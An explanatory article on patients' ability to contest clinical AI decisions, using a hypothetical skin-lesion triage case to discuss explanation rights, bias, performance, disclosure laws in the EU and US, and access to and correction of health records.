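# How patients can contest medical AI: health data, bias, performance and the role of clinicians

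## What it means for a patient to contest medical AI

A clinical AI system is software, usually built with machine learning, whose output informs or makes a decision about a patient's diagnosis, triage or treatment. Hospitals use these systems to read scans and photographs, estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, sort referrals by urgency and draft notes. To contest one of these decisions is to challenge it as wrong or unfair and ask someone to re-examine it and, if necessary, change it. Patients have always contested doctors' decisions by arguing, going to another doctor or filing a complaint. Software makes this harder because the patient may not know that a system was involved, and the clinician may be unable to explain how it reached its result.

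Joan, a hypothetical patient, has a skin lesion that worries her. A clinic photographs it and feeds the picture to an AI triage system. The system rates the lesion low risk, and the clinic discharges her. Joan thinks the rating may be wrong.

### What the system did

Every clinical AI system takes in data about a patient and returns a score, a label or a piece of text. Joan's input data are the photograph and perhaps a few facts such as her age. The software converts the photograph into numbers and uses them to calculate a score, which estimates how likely the lesion is to be cancer. If the score is below a threshold, the screen shows the label "low risk". People choose the threshold, either at the developer (the company or institution that builds the system and places it on the market) or at the deployer (the hospital or clinic that uses it on patients). Systems built on language models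 return text instead, such as a summary of a consultation or a suggested diagnosis.

*Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Mundzic, Bogdanffy and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning as algorithms that learn patterns from large datasets and use them to make predictions. Deep learning, a more complex form that works well for images, uses a network of connected nodes arranged in layers. Developers train the network on pictures that people have labelled as cancer or harmless. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the strength of the connections to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. Developers then test the network on labelled pictures that were not used in training.

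No one writes down a rule such as "an irregular border means danger". Training produces a very large set of numbers, and the engineers who designed the network cannot tell from them why one photograph scored low. The network picks up whatever regularities the training pictures contain, whether or not they are causes, and a small change in a seemingly irrelevant part of the input can alter which features count. Such a network is called a "black box".

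### Contesting and its neighbours

Some things Joan might do resemble contesting but fall short of it, such as asking for an explanation. She could receive a good one and remain discharged. Some lawyers still hold that a challenge requires an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument that a person can contest a decision only on the basis of how it was reached. How much explanation a challenge needs is a separate question.

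Consent and refusal come earlier, when Joan could have agreed to the use of AI or asked for care without it. Yu (2026) writes in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that "information is not agency, and consent is not contestability". A patient who agreed to AI triage has not agreed to a wrong result. Yu adds that a right to refuse means little where the clinic has no reasonable alternative to offer.

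Computer scientists also write about recourse, meaning the changes a person could make to get a better result next time. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might pay off a debt. The idea transfers badly to medicine, because Joan wants an accurate result rather than a favourable one. A lower risk score would not help her if the lesion is a melanoma.

Asking for a human to look at the case falls short of contesting the decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* argues that, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), asking for human intervention is not the same as asking for a different outcome, and the right to express a point of view does not oblige anyone to act on it.

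Patients can contest a medical AI system's objective as well as its result. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* includes this power in contestability because a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's, even when the clinical facts are identical. Joan could accept that the software computed her score correctly and still object that the clinic had set the threshold to save dermatology appointments.

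### Four dimensions and thirteen pieces of information

The philosophers Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, examine how much a patient in Joan's position needs to know. They begin with the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software profiles them. This could mean that the clinic need only tell Joan that a machine assessed her health data, or that it must show why "low risk" was scientifically the best possible account of her signs and symptoms. Ploug and Holm decide how much is required by considering the explanation's purpose. The same regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, so they argue that an explanation should contain whatever a person needs to do so.

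Ploug and Holm then dismiss the bare right to disagree as "empty". Joan can tell the clinic that she disagrees, and a receptionist can record it, but the clinic need not act on it. They think only effective contestation is worth having, by which they mean a challenge backed by a demand for an adequate explanation.

They then ask which aspects of an AI diagnosis a patient could have reason to attack, and tie each to an interest that already carries moral weight:

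- **Data.** Health records can be sensitive, and they can also be outdated, one-sided, incomplete or simply wrong. The interests at stake are privacy and protection from harm.
- **Bias.** The training data, or the people who labelled them, may pass on a slant that leads the system to treat some groups worse without good reason. Here the interest is freedom from discrimination.
- **Performance.** A system that outperforms doctors on average will still misdiagnose particular people, and they have an interest in protecting themselves from that harm.
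- **Division of labour.** A clinician who merely ratifies the output may slide into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong, and may lose skill over time. This again exposes patients to harm.

Thirteen items of information follow. Five concern performance, because Joan cannot contest her result with an error rate alone. Knowing that a system sometimes fails gives her no reason to think it failed in her case. She also needs to know what drove her result, what other results were possible and what would justify reconsidering it.

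| Dimension | Item | What the patient can ask to know | Joan's version of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | Types of personal data used | Only the photograph, or also her age and history? |
| Data | 2 | Sources of the data | Who took the picture, and which record supplied the rest? |
| Bias | 3 | Data on which the developer trained the system | Did the training pictures include skin like hers? |
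| Bias | 4 | Who labelled the training data | Who decided which pictures showed cancer? |
| Bias | 5 | Tests for bias, and for which kinds | Did anyone compare results by skin colour, age or sex? |
| Performance | 6 | The system's performance | How often does it miss a cancer or raise a false alarm? |
| Performance | 7 | The tests behind the performance figures | On which patients, and with what sort of camera? |
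| Performance | 8 | Key input data behind this decision | Which features of the picture led to the low rating? |
| Performance | 9 | Alternatives, with their probabilities | How likely was melanoma, by the system's own estimate? |
| Performance | 10 | Conditions for reconsidering | What change in the lesion would reopen her case? |
| Who decided | 11 | The AI system's part in the decision | Did the rating advise the clinic or settle the discharge? |
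| Who decided | 12 | The health professionals' part | Did a clinician look at the picture? |
| Who decided | 13 | Legal responsibility for the decision | Who answers for the discharge? |

Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be content with their clinician's explanation, and they derive only one duty that applies every time, which is to tell the patient that an AI system gave advice and that the clinician used it. The other information on the list must be available on request, so developers and hospitals have to keep all thirteen items ready and train staff to explain them. If the answers about training, labelling and testing make bias plausible, the patient also gains a right to an investigation of her own case.

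The article covers information in much more detail than procedure. It does not settle who should hear Joan's challenge, how quickly, or what power they should have to reverse the discharge. A patient who gets good answers on all thirteen items but has no reviewer is close to having the empty right that Ploug and Holm reject. Their later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2021), expands the list to fourteen items and adds conditions on the right itself, including that it must be effective in protecting patients and proportional to the burdens it places on others.

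### Double standards and lost accuracy

One objection to the thirteen items is that nobody asks as much of doctors, who also have biases, make mistakes and cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning. Ploug and Holm accept this and conclude that patients should be able to contest human diagnoses too. The information would differ, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data, but they leave the list for doctors to later work.

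The reply is therefore sound in principle but incomplete in practice. Joan could ask for the system's miss rate, but few clinics could tell her their own dermatologists' miss rates. Some of this asymmetry is defensible. A patient can question a dermatologist face to face, and one dermatologist's blind spot affects only that dermatologist's patients, whereas a flaw in a widely sold system recurs wherever clinics use it.

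The other complaint is that requiring explanations may push hospitals towards less accurate models, if only simple models can be explained. This assumes that a person must be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time. Ploug and Holm answer that contestability requires far less. The information they call for is mostly about how developers built and tested the system and how the clinic uses it. Collecting it takes money and staff time but does not change the model.

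The claim that contestability requires no loss of accuracy seems right for ten of the thirteen items. It is harder to defend for items 8, 9 and 10, because they concern a single result, and with an opaque model the answer to item 8 has to come from an additional explanation method that may misdescribe what the model did. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same authors, starts from the more cautious premise that maximal transparency and performance really do conflict for now. The two positions are compatible, since contestability requires much less than maximal transparency, but the claim of no lost accuracy holds only if a rough answer to item 8 is acceptable.

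### Rivals to a right to contest

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to emphasize explanation. Their position, reliabilism, holds that accuracy matters more than explainability. *The Allure of Simplicity*, one of the papers that discuss it, describes its rationale as an argument from consistency, that medicine should judge AI by the same standards of evidence as its other interventions. Medical history supports them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, Joan should want proof that the triage system finds melanomas in patients like her, and an account of which pixels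 mattered might only give her false confidence.

Much of this supports items 6 and 7. Patients need proof that a system works to judge its performance, and reliabilists would want every developer to provide it. But a trial measures how a system performs across many patients. Even if Joan lost the argument about explanation, she could still have a good case, because a trial cannot establish whether her photograph was out of focus, whether the clinic attached the right record, or whether anyone looked at the result.

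Existing rights let Joan complain but give her little information to support her complaint, which weakens a second rival view, that patients already have the rights they need. In many countries, patients can see their records, question their doctor, get a second opinion, complain and sue. Ploug and Holm's own 2021 chapter partly supports this view, since it treats the right to contest AI as one application of a general right to contest medical decisions. But that general right developed for decisions that a clinician could explain. Medical records do not normally show who labelled the images used to train an AI, and a hospital cannot disclose this information if it never obtained it. *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients’ Rights* (2025) adds the legal argument that, as the EU takes over more of the regulation of health AI, national laws no longer suffice to protect patients from its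 particular risks.

The case for regulating the product is stronger. A regulator that keeps a bad triage system off the market protects every patient, including those who would never think to object, while a successful challenge by Joan may help only her. The scholars featured in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* argue that a system should meet tests of safety, efficacy and equity before anyone decides which uses need a patient's consent and which are part of how a hospital runs.

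That order is sensible, but approval cannot cover everything that goes wrong afterwards with one patient. It can also leave patients as bystanders. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* makes this criticism of the EU AI Act, which emphasises obligations on companies and hospitals over new rights for individuals. Ploug and Holm press the same point. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, proposed second opinions as a remedy for the inadequacy of risk-based regulation, and in 2025 they joined three colleagues in a wider call for patient rights. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, the five authors find that such regulation overlooks individual patients' preferences, the systemic and long-term effects of AI, and patients' lack of power in the regulatory process.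 They ask for four rights:

- to request an explanation;
- to give or withdraw consent;
- to seek a second opinion;
- to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent.

Contesting does not appear under its own name. A patient would have to assemble a challenge from the explanation and the second opinion.

The last rival view is the hardest to answer because it concerns patients themselves. Pelled and Tavory develop it in *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming law article summarised in Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*. They argue that current regulation is designed for an autonomous rights holder who receives notice, weighs it and seeks a remedy after harm, whereas real patients are often anxious, confused, impaired or dependent on professional judgment. Giving them more information and rights may simply shift the system's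 responsibility onto them. Yu lists cases in which the rights fail outright: emergencies that leave no time for disclosure, unconscious or delirious patients, children, and families who disagree. Yu observes that formally equal rights are hardest to use for the patients who stand to gain most from them. Information can also do harm. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study on computerised electrocardiogram reading, one clinician reported that explanations usually left patients more anxious.

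Joan's case makes the difficulty worse because her clinic received a normal result from the system, and most people who hear such news go home relieved. A patient whose melanoma was missed sees less reason to complain than one who had a false alarm, but needs to much more. Joan happens to be worried, but a right to contest that depends on the patient being worried won't help many others in her position.

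Pelled and Tavory call notice, transparency and remedies necessary, but they want regulators to ask further questions, such as whether a worried patient has a reliable way to reach a person and whether it is clear who is responsible for bad advice. That is a reason to put more of the burden on the clinic, which could check a share of its low-risk ratings without waiting for anyone to object, but it hardly justifies denying Joan the means to object.

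### What patients say they want

There is little direct evidence on whether patients want to dispute AI. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on fifteen focus groups held with 87 people in the United States between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants wanted to be able to dispute an AI recommendation and correct it if they believed it was wrong. They also wanted to opt out of AI, and they expected their clinicians to catch its mistakes. Several had found errors in their own medical records. None reported any experience of AI affecting their care, 93% were white, and nearly half had worked in health care or health science.

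Later reviews add rather little new evidence. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* reports that patients stress the right to question and correct AI, but the quotation it gives as support comes from Richardson's focus groups. The 87 people in those groups also make up just over half of the 170 participants in the review by Mundzic and colleagues.

Surveys reach far more people but mostly ask how they would trade explanation against accuracy. The answers vary with how the question is designed. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the question, 70.2% preferred an AI with high accuracy and a comprehensible decision path to a more accurate one with an incomprehensible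 path. But *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries in which 86–92% chose accuracy for health care, according to figures in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. The latter paper also cites a survey of dermatology patients, whose situation is closer to Joan's. They ranked explainability somewhat above diagnostic accuracy, and 41.6% would not rely on a system whose decisions neither they nor their clinician could trace.

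Two surveys that split the choice into several attributes help explain the disagreement. Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 Danes to choose between hypothetical systems and calculated how much each attribute weighed in their choices. A physician's responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%. But every system performed at least as well as a physician, so respondents never had to consider one that performed worse.

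Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imagined visits in which AI diagnosed a photographed rash, a task very like Joan's. The choices did include AI systems that performed worse than a general practitioner. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI performed better than a specialist, and 18.4 points more likely if a clinician was present. People seem to care a good deal about accuracy when they can't take it for granted.

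Patients more consistently want a responsible clinician. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to diagnose together, with the physician making the final decision. This fits the fourth of Ploug and Holm's dimensions and suggests that Joan would first ask whether a doctor had looked at her picture.

Disclosure alone may help patients least when it comes to bias. Respondents in the American survey preferred a system trained on representative data, but they were no less willing to choose one trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than one whose training data they knew nothing about. Perhaps they assumed the worst when they were told nothing, or perhaps the description meant little to them without someone to explain how the data could affect their own diagnosis.

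## Finding out that AI was used

Joan can't ask for any of the thirteen items until she knows that AI was used, and she may not learn this during her visit. A nurse photographs the lesion and Joan later gets a letter saying it is low risk, so she will probably assume that a doctor looked at the photograph.

### Which uses, when, and in what detail

If a hospital announced every piece of software it used, patients would soon stop paying attention. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of 42 patients said it was important to hear about every use of AI in their care. In focus groups, some of them wanted to know about AI in diagnosis, surgery and monitoring but didn't need notices about appointment scheduling. One wanted to know about device monitoring in order to have someone to contact if it went wrong.

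For *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) interviewed stroke survivors, relatives and clinicians, who imagined AI in four roles: an administrative assistant, decision support, a system whose recommendation stands unless the clinician actively rejects it, and a fully autonomous system. The case for telling patients about the AI gets stronger as its role becomes more autonomous. If no clinician looked at Joan's photograph, her triage was fully autonomous, so the case for telling her is strongest.

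A workable test is whether an error by the tool could have changed this patient's care without anyone noticing. Triage and diagnosis tools easily meet this test, while room-booking software rarely does. AI-drafted messages and notes fall in between, because a clinician who reads a draft properly takes responsibility for it, but an error they miss can mislead the next doctor. (The recordings made by note-taking tools raise separate questions about health data.) Software described as "background" can also affect care. For example, a program that only reorders a radiologist's worklist doesn't diagnose anyone, but it makes the patient it puts at the bottom wait longer.

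Timing matters too. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to hear about AI before clinicians used it on them, and one also wanted to know whether AI had made a particular finding. No single notice can do both jobs, since before the photograph the clinic can only tell Joan what the software will do. To contest the result she needs to know what it did. A typical advance notice might read:

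> This clinic uses artificial intelligence to support your care.

A statement about Joan's own case would look more like this (the product and the doctor are invented):

> On 4 March a nurse photographed the lesion on your shoulder. A program called DermSort, version 3.2, assessed the photograph and the age in your record, and rated the lesion low risk. We discharged you based on that rating. No clinician looked at the photograph. Dr Patel is responsible for the decision. You can question the decision by calling the number below.

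The advance notice applies to every patient at the clinic, so it gives Joan nothing to dispute. It doesn't meet Ploug and Holm's minimum, because it doesn't tell her that AI played any part in her own result. The longer statement covers five of their thirteen items: the data, their sources, the roles of the software and the staff, and who is responsible. Joan, or someone helping her, can also use the product name and version to look for the developer's account of how it trained and tested the system.

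Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a layered notice that should take 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician first says in one sentence that AI will assist and a human remains responsible. A 30-second "AI Fact Label" then covers the intended use, main limitations and any groups for whom the system works less well. Patients who want more can follow a link, and the clinician asks them to explain in their own words what the AI adds. The record stores the system's name and version.

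The layers are a sensible way to address overload, though Li and colleagues offer no patient data on whether they work. The opening sentence also needs careful wording, because a promise that AI would "assist your clinician" would be false in Joan's clinic if the rating alone decided her discharge.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The AI Act's main disclosure duty for conversational systems took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, developers must design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

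Whether the duty applies depends mostly on the word "directly". The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to health-care chatbots, but not to transcription tools, decision support that runs in the background, or messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent. Joan's system is not covered because the clinic's staff received its output. If she had uploaded the photograph to an app that answered her, the developer would probably have had to tell her that she was interacting with AI.

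Paragraph 11 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. It covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic software. That software usually counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, because it is a medical device. The starting dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, but paragraph 11 will not help Joan on either date. Article 86, on explanations, is also limited to Annex III. The GDPR separately requires clinics to disclose certain solely automated decisions, which could help Joan only if no clinician had a meaningful part in her discharge.

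Italy has a much wider rule in Law 132/2025, which came into force on 10 October 2025, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). FNOMCeO (2025), the federation of Italy's medical associations, summarises Article 7 as giving patients a right to be informed about the use of AI technologies in their care. The right makes no exception for background tools. It also sets no deadline, wording or level of detail, so a clinic could plausibly claim that a poster is enough. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Le norme italiane sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* notes that the same article leaves decisions to medical professionals. An Italian clinic therefore could not lawfully let software decide to discharge Joan, even if it told her about the AI.

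California took a narrower approach. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed it. LexBlog explains that the law defines generative AI as AI that creates new, "synthetic" content, which excludes software that only makes predictions or recommendations. Oddly, if a language model wrote Joan's discharge letter and nobody checked it, the law would require the clinic to label the letter but not to tell her about the software that rated her lesion.

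Texas law comes closest to covering Joan's situation. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, extends disclosure to AI used in relation to a health care service or treatment. Patients must receive this disclosure by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But House Bill 149 takes its disclosure requirement from a clause about government systems that interact with consumers, so it is arguable whether the requirement covers tools that patients never interact with. Neither statute requires a clinic to tell Joan what the system concluded.

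| Rule | Chatbot answering a patient's clinical question | Risk rating shown only to staff | Drafted message that a clinician reviews | AI-written consultation notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, AB 3030 | Yes, if generative | No | No | No, if they stay with staff |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Only if a practitioner uses it for diagnosis | Yes, if a practitioner uses it for diagnosis | Only if it involves AI diagnosis | Only if they involve AI diagnosis |
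| Texas, HB 149 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |

### Is AI use a material fact?

If no statute requires disclosure, an American patient might rely on informed consent, the doctrine that doctors must tell patients what matters to a decision about their care. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable patient would find it significant in deciding whether to go ahead with treatment. Many states instead use a standard based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose, which is harder for patients to meet while most doctors say nothing about AI.

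Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that nonhuman judgment is itself material under the *Canterbury* test. Rodriguez compares AI to situations where courts already consider it relevant who exercises judgment over a patient, such as when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Radiology software that flags abnormalities and shapes a radiologist's first impression plays a similar part in diagnosis, and patients don't see it. Rodriguez would require disclosure once AI moves from background tool to "meaningful participant". Under this rule, no one would have to explain the technology, let patients veto it or provide care without it.

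Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is more doubtful about what existing doctrine supports. Cohen identifies a few situations in which the doctrine might cover AI: the patient asks, the system is especially opaque, it plays an outsized role in the decision, or the hospital uses it to cut costs rather than improve health. Even then, the outcome is uncertain. Joan's case could fit all four if she asks and the clinic set its threshold to save dermatology appointments. *Race in the Machine* separately argues for disclosure during the consent process when a system is likely to encode racial inequities.

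Opponents reply that nobody asks which books a doctor reads, a comparison made by an AI developer interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*. Some patients in that study took a similar view. A patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared AI to a plumber's tools, which customers don't ask about, but another patient in the same study wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture.

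The comparison with books is fair when a doctor uses AI to look something up. It doesn't fit Joan's case, because a textbook contains no assessment of her lesion and a doctor who consults one still has to examine her. The suture example is about permission, but a clinic can tell a patient about a tool without giving her control over its use.

A harder objection to disclosure comes from *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025), which rejects the usual view that clinicians have this obligation. One of its arguments is that mandatory disclosure could help institutions escape accountability, since a hospital could answer a complaint by pointing out that the patient knew about the AI. That is a good reason to ensure that notices don't waive liability, but a weaker reason to keep Joan uninformed.

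Hospitals have not agreed on whether to tell patients about AI use. In September 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reported a debate between the chief health information officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the chief executive of the company K Health and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research.

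Consent may be the wrong basis for Joan's claim anyway, because the doctrine concerns choices about care and the clinic offered her no treatment to accept or refuse. She needs the information because she cannot challenge the discharge without it, and she would need it even if she would have agreed to AI triage beforehand.

### What disclosure does to trust

Clinics have a practical reason not to tell patients that they use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Mentioning any of these uses lowered the doctor's ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Willingness to make an appointment, on a five-point scale, was 3.61 with no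 mention of AI, 3.32 with administrative AI and 3.16 with diagnostic AI.

These effects are fairly small, and an advertisement for a stranger is a poor model of a conversation with one's own doctor. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to ordinary care. In late 2023 the researchers sent hypothetical exchanges to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 responded. The replies in these exchanges concerned a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies and a language model wrote the others. Regardless of who wrote a reply, the researchers varied whether it was attributed to a human, attributed to AI or left unlabelled.

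Respondents rated their satisfaction with the AI's replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale. Labelling a reply as written by AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and 0.09 compared with no label. Overall, 78% were satisfied when told that AI had written the message, compared with 81% when told nothing. The label's effect did not detectably vary with the seriousness of the topic. The respondents were volunteers, and about four in five of those who reported their education had a degree, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other groups.

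Not saying who wrote the message had much the same effect as naming a human author. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. If so, patients like Joan who aren't told about the AI are left with a false belief, and some of the trust a clinic loses by disclosing AI use was based on a doctor's review that never happened.

The wording that patients prefer may not be the most informative. Of five disclosures, the one most often put first (by 33% of respondents) named the doctor as the writer, "with the support of automated tools", and did not use the words "artificial intelligence". A clinic that chose its notices by satisfaction scores would tend to choose wording like this, which would probably not meet California's requirements for unreviewed messages.

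### How disclosure fails

Blanket notices are the easiest way to comply, but they give patients the least information. The European Commission rejects general statements such as "Services on this website use AI" and disclosures made only in terms and conditions. But its guidance on this point concerns systems that interact with people directly. A clinic whose software doesn't interact with patients can put the same statement on a registration form without breaching Article 50(1).

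In an emergency, there may be no time to give notice, or the patient may be unconscious. Texas allows notice to be delayed, and Li and colleagues propose that staff document the delay and complete the process as soon as possible. This depends on someone remembering after the patient has moved to another ward or gone home. Under Article 26, deployers may only have to keep a high-risk system's logs for six months, so a patient who learns about the AI a year later may find that the record of what it did has been deleted.

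Many notices go unread. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that appear everywhere, and disclosing trivial uses more often would make it worse. Some people don't want the notice at all. *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* found that explanations reassured some participants, while others expected not to understand them and trusted Britain's National Health Service to have tested its tools. Patients who get good news have little reason to read further, so Joan's clinic would do better to put the disclosure in the sentence that gives her result: a computer program rated the lesion low risk, and no doctor has looked at the photograph.

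## Getting and correcting the health data the system used

Once Joan learns that a program rated her lesion from a photograph and the age in her record, she can check both. She doesn't need to understand the program, because she knows her age and what the lesion looks like better than the clinic does.

A challenge to the data has six steps:

1. Ask which types of data the system used and where each came from.
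2. Get a copy of those data as they stood when the system ran.
3. Compare them with the facts, looking for blanks as well as mistakes.
4. Ask the clinic to correct errors, and to mark as disputed anything it refuses to change.
5. Ask the clinic to run the system again on the corrected data.
6. Find out who else holds the old data or the old result, and check that the correction reaches them.

These steps can take months, so anyone who fears a melanoma should ask for a doctor to look at the lesion straight away and pursue the data at the same time.

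### What the system received

The chart Joan can read today may differ from what the program saw in March. Clinicians amend notes, and test results arrive late. Hospital software often sends an AI system only selected fields, and may shrink an image or fill a gap with a default value on the way. Joan's request therefore has to be specific:

> Please send me the data that DermSort used on 4 March and the result it gave. The data should include the image file, every other value it received (including blanks and defaults), and the source and date of each. Please do not send the current version of my record instead.

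If the clinic kept no copy of what it sent, Joan can only compare the result with a record that may have changed since.

Blanks in a health record matter because a system can treat them as information. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient survived three years, regardless of the result. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a model trained on such records can learn to treat a missing test as a sign that the doctor wasn't worried. A patient who had the test at another hospital may then look healthier than she is.

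Suppose Joan told the nurse that the lesion had grown. DermSort uses only a photograph and the patient's age, so it never received this information, and correcting her record won't change the rating. She needs a clinician who will take the growth into account.

### How often records are wrong

*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one of their notes in the past year, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those thought it was serious. The most common very serious mistakes were wrong diagnoses and wrong medical histories. Nobody checked these reports against the facts, and patients can't notice every error, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, reported in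 2025 that 23% of adults had noticed inaccurate or missing details in their records.

People wrote most of those notes. AI note-taking tools, which record a consultation and draft the note, can add new kinds of error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences that language models had written from consultation transcripts. The models had made up 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If made-up sentences were spread randomly, about a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The models had also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences that clinicians checked. Current models probably do better, and the clinician is supposed to check each draft.

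Some hospitals would struggle to say how well their AI tools perform. In *How does Generative AI Affect Patients' Rights?*, Capella cites a survey in which 57% of Dutch hospitals used generative AI, but only 29% were clear about how often they retested or retrained their AI models. Capella also notes that EU medical device rules don't cover software that only summarises reports or drafts referral letters. But if such software adds an invented symptom to a note, that symptom can become input data for the next system that reads the record.

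Patients are good at catching these errors because they were at the appointment. They should read the note soon afterward, since clinics often delete the recording, which may be the only proof of what anyone said.

### Rights to see and correct the data

In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR lets patients get a copy of their personal data and information about its source, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) give similar rights but allow more grounds for refusal.

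| | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to provide a copy | One month, extendable by two | 30 days, extendable once by 30 |
| Time to act on a correction | One month, extendable by two | 60 days, extendable once by 30 |
| If the clinic refuses | Complaint to the data protection authority, or court | Statement of disagreement attached to the record; complaint to the federal health department |
| Copies held elsewhere | Clinic tells recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Clinic tells people the patient names, and others it knows may rely on the old data |

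Under the GDPR, patients do not have to explain why they want their data. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted it to sue the dentist. Patients who dispute an entry can also demand under Article 18 that the clinic stop using it for most purposes while the clinic checks it.

HIPAA's right of access covers a "designated record set", which includes medical and billing records and any other records, kept by or for a provider, that it uses to make decisions about patients. An AI score that affected a patient's care fits that description, even if it is stored in separate software and never appears in the chart. If the clinic discharged Joan because of the rating, she should be able to see it. She would have a weaker claim to a score from a trial run that no clinician used. If she asks the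 provider to amend an entry, it can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete. It can also refuse if somebody else created the entry, unless that person or organisation is no longer available to amend it.

Medical opinions are harder to correct than facts. If a doctor suspected bipolar disorder in 2019 and later ruled it out, the original note is still an accurate record of what the doctor thought at the time, so a clinic will usually keep it and add the later finding. A human reader can see both, but an AI system that reads only diagnosis codes may miss the addition. The patient should therefore ask the clinic to change the code or mark it as resolved, and to add a note.

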